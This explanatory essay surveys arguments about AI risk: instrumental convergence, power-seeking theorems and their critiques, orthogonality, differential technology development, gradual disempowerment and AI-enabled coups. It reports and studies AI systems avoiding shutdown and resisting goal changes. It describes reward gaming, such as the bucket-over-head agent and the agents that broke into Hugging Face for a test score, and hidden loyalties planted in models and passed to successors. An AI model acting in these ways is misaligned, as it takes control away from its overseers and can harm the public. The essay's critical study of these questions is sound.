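The usual explanation of why an AI would act against human interests is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to another goal, and some means are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's example is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire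 money and computing power, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these means are forms of power.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't choose an AI system's goals with today's methods. Training rewards behaviour, and the aims that produce good behaviour in training may be quite different from those the developers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligent system with unplanned aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and then, as Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect loss of control by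 default.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the book's website, argues that even if an AI valued something people could provide, healthy and free people would rarely be the best way to get it. Similarly, people keep cows for milk and meat, but would keep far fewer if they could make both some other way.

According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The comparison with evolution bears only on the first question and doesn't settle it. Unlike evolution, developers can test what they produce and correct it, though less reliably than they would like.

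Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong aims. One agent was meant to water tomato plants, but its reward depended on how many dry plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both systems were very simple. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were much more capable, but they seem to have been trying to get a good test result. Nobody has shown that an AI system has redirected a company's research or planted its own aims in a successor. Chan and colleagues discuss the corruption of successors only as a possibility.

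### Would a clever machine want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fears of this kind confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection among competing animals, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019.

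They are right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition. But the robot in Russell's example has no urge to dominate or even to live. It avoids being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee. When Russell put this to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. This objection is better than the one about drives, but it assumes that designers write down a machine's goals. Developers train today's language models on examples and rewards, and then have to test the models to find out what they have learned.

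Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful and asks what follows. He separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

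Only the last of these leads to catastrophe, and it needs far more support than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would have to care very little about anything else before it would disempower humanity to get what it wanted. Misalignment can also be harmless, as it would be in a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea.

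Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme aims in systems that understand people well. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. But Thorstad is right that whoever claims misalignment will be extreme bears the burden of proof.

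### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to meet that burden with mathematics. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and others, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They imagine an agent that moves between states and gets a reward in each one. They define its power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it makes the best choices. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have.

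Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A switched-off agent stays in a single state forever, and the formula gives it a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to any of n states and remain there has a power of n/(n + 1), which increases with the number of options, from 2/3 for two states to 10/11 for ten.

The theorem about behaviour rests on counting the ways to assign rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between being off and settling in one of two rooms, and the rewards for these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, two give the highest reward to being off and four favour staying on. Turner and his colleagues prove a general version of this, and infer that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

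One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anyone. Even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks "power" in the theorem's sense.

He also shows that the result can easily be reversed. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a hundred harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, with no way out. Dreamland then contains 100 of the 102 possible places for the highest reward, so by the same counting method most agents should choose to go there. If we object that any sensible agent would see the hundred states as much the same, we can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states, as the original argument did.

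Thorstad's other objection is stronger, because it applies however the designers define the states. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do with shuffled rewards is irrelevant. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values among helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was likely to become one. His values came from his upbringing, just as an AI system's aims come from its training. The dispute is about whether training gives AI systems decent aims, and the theorem doesn't help to settle it.

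#### When the prize is nearly everything

Tarsney tries to defend what is true in instrumental convergence. He drops Turner's assumptions about rewards and treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

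But many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because its chance of being satisfied is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

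The difficulty shrinks if the agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Neither agent could do better, although the one that fears a single disaster would be equally content with the first option. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to a system with a good chance of controlling everything than to one surrounded by rivals, where a bid for power is risky and requires sacrifices.

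This makes the argument about aims depend partly on the argument about growth. A misaligned system has little to gain from a bid for control if AI improves gradually and several companies keep pace with each other, but it has much more to gain if it pulls far ahead. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to align them.

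### Two meanings of "intelligence"

All this supposes that a superintelligent system could hold on to a foolish goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the supposition hides a mistake. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
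3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Bostrom named the claim about goals the "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about AI escaping human control through an intelligence explosion, it means general intelligence, like a person's but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a system has, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. People can ask whether a goal is worth having. A system with more general intelligence than ours should be able to do so too, and then it might not keep the goal.

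Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to consider that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary, because a program that can look beyond the board far enough to plan a bank robbery ought to be able to examine its own goal.

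Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. The Go program can consider whether to give up Go for something worthier, but it can only compare the two goals by how many games it will win. By that standard, changing goals is nearly always a bad choice.

Häggström allows for exceptions. He imagines that a stronger AI captures one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing would lead to more paperclips, so the captured AI changes its goal.

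He also admits that his reply could fail, but only if objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, the moral facts might not favour people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the right thing to do is turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are poorly suited to that.

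Häggström's reply shows that the argument can use one sense of intelligence throughout. But it relies on a system with a single fixed goal, and he concedes that assuming such goals can be stable is a little circular. Today's language models aren't much like that, because they do different things for different users and developers keep changing them through further training. It is also doubtful that reflection would make people safer. A research system that revised its goals by its own judgement might end up with better ones, but its developers would no longer know what it was going to work on. Müller and Cannon themselves expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

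### Dangerous inventions that arrive first

Technology can also harm people even when every AI system does what its user asks. If AI speeds up research in general, it speeds up research on both weapons and defences, and the outcome depends on which are developed first.

In 2002, Bostrom described a policy for this, which he called "differential technological development". Under it, governments and researchers would slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that if research continues, people will eventually discover nearly every important capability that is possible. Changing the order of discoveries, as this policy does, may then be more realistic than preventing one for good. For example, a vaccine that can be adapted to new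 viruses is far more useful if it comes before a cheap way of making those viruses.

A small calculation shows why speed matters. If threats arrive at a steady rate, then on average

open threats = new threats per year × years needed to counter each one

Suppose a new threat appears every two years and takes a year to counter. One threat is then open half of the time, so the average number of open threats is 0.5. The table shows what happens if AI makes threats appear ten times as often. In the third row, laboratory work, which takes up half of each year-long response, also becomes ten times as fast, while the other half, manufacture and distribution, takes as long as before. All the numbers are invented.

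| New threats per year | Time to counter each | Threats open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 year | 5 |
| 5 | 0.55 years | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0.1 years | 0.5 |

If defences speed up as much as threats, the world is no worse off than before. If they don't speed up at all, people face five open threats at any time.

Faster technological progress does more harm when the threats it creates compete for the same defenders. Suppose a team can counter one threat a year. If twenty threats arrive over forty years, the team has time to spare. If they arrive over four years, the backlog grows by four a year, and the last threats stay open for much longer than a year. Without that competition, faster arrival isn't obviously worse, because twenty threats that each stay open for a year add up to twenty threat-years of exposure in both cases.

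Ord expects recursive self-improvement to have this lopsided effect within AI, because it would probably speed up AI's capabilities more than safety research, discussion within companies or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. Chan and colleagues also worry about the order of AI advances, because a model that can help design a virus might arrive before developers have safeguards good enough to stop people misusing it.

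This argument depends heavily on the claim that defences will lag behind attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could make some fields safer if it helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence so far comes from computer security, where the discovery of flaws has sped up much more than attackers' known use of them. That is mildly reassuring about software, which developers can patch in a day, but offers little reassurance about biological viruses.

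Differential development is also hard to carry out, because the same work can often be used for both protection and harm. For example, discovering why one strain of a pathogen spreads faster than another helps people design vaccines, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a more dangerous strain.

### When institutions stop needing people

AI could also change what technology is for without a sudden breakthrough, a hostile system or a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

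Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and most of them have money to spend because somebody needs their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given even autocratic rulers a reason to build schools. Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out.

If AI can do the work more cheaply, each of these supports weakens, even if nobody intends it. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more likely to switch to AI.

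Technological progress could turn away from human interests if AI reduced people's share of spending. Suppose companies allocate research in proportion to spending, and people's share of spending falls from 70 per cent to 7 per cent while the economy grows twentyfold. People would spend twice as much as before (7 per cent of 20 is 1.4, while 70 per cent of 1 is 0.7), and most of them might feel prosperous. But 93 per cent of research would serve other purposes, such as building more computing infrastructure for AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In the "absolute" kind, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

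Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to use politics to protect their place in the economy, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process.

It is doubtful that people would have no power if nobody needed their work, because somebody would still own the AI. If ordinary people own shares in the AI companies, or governments tax the companies and pay everyone an income, the money still reaches people who can spend and vote freely. Kulveit and colleagues mention both possibilities but expect people's influence over economic decisions to shrink anyway. Oil-producing countries are a rough test of what happens when a government can fund itself without taxing its citizens' work. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy,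 but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which institutions are in place before the money arrives.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted AI progress. This one does, but the progress doesn't have to be very fast. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires AI to become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, however long that takes. Bottlenecks that prevented an intelligence explosion might only give people more time to respond.

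This is still mostly argument, but Kulveit and colleagues give one small example from culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now easily fall into the same behaviour. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduce it readily. If workers' share of national income fell, that would be a more important sign, though it could have causes other than AI.

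### A few people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody will be in control, whereas Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone could use AI to seize power. Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, and those people can refuse. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, and civil servants may leak the plan. If AI systems could do those jobs, a would-be dictator would need far fewer willing helpers.

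Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey one person and ignore the law. Someone at an AI company might build a loyalty into its models that would stay hidden while governments and armies adopted them. Or a company's leaders might keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

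A group like this could direct research as well as soldiers. It could put millions of AI researchers to work on surveillance, cyberweapons and persuasion, and none on anything that would help its opponents. If those researchers also built the next models, they could pass a secret loyalty on to them.

An intelligence explosion would make this easier by widening the gap between competitors. If the leader's research goes ten times as fast, a company six months behind would trail by five years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this wider gap would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

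A developer with a lead in research would still face obstacles to taking control of a country. It would need factories to build new weapons, and its staff, its government and foreign spies would all have chances to notice. Other developers may also catch up before it can use its advantage. If an AI had a secret loyalty, that loyalty would have to survive testing and retraining by people looking for it. Coups are common in history, but no one is known to have carried one out with AI in place of soldiers and officials, so the argument depends on what future systems could do.

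A coup of this kind works only if the AI does what the plotters want. Research that makes AI systems obey their operators more reliably therefore reduces the danger from misaligned AI, but could increase the danger from the operators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest models among several independent bodies. But wider access also increases the chance that some group will use a powerful model to invent something dangerous before anyone has a defence.
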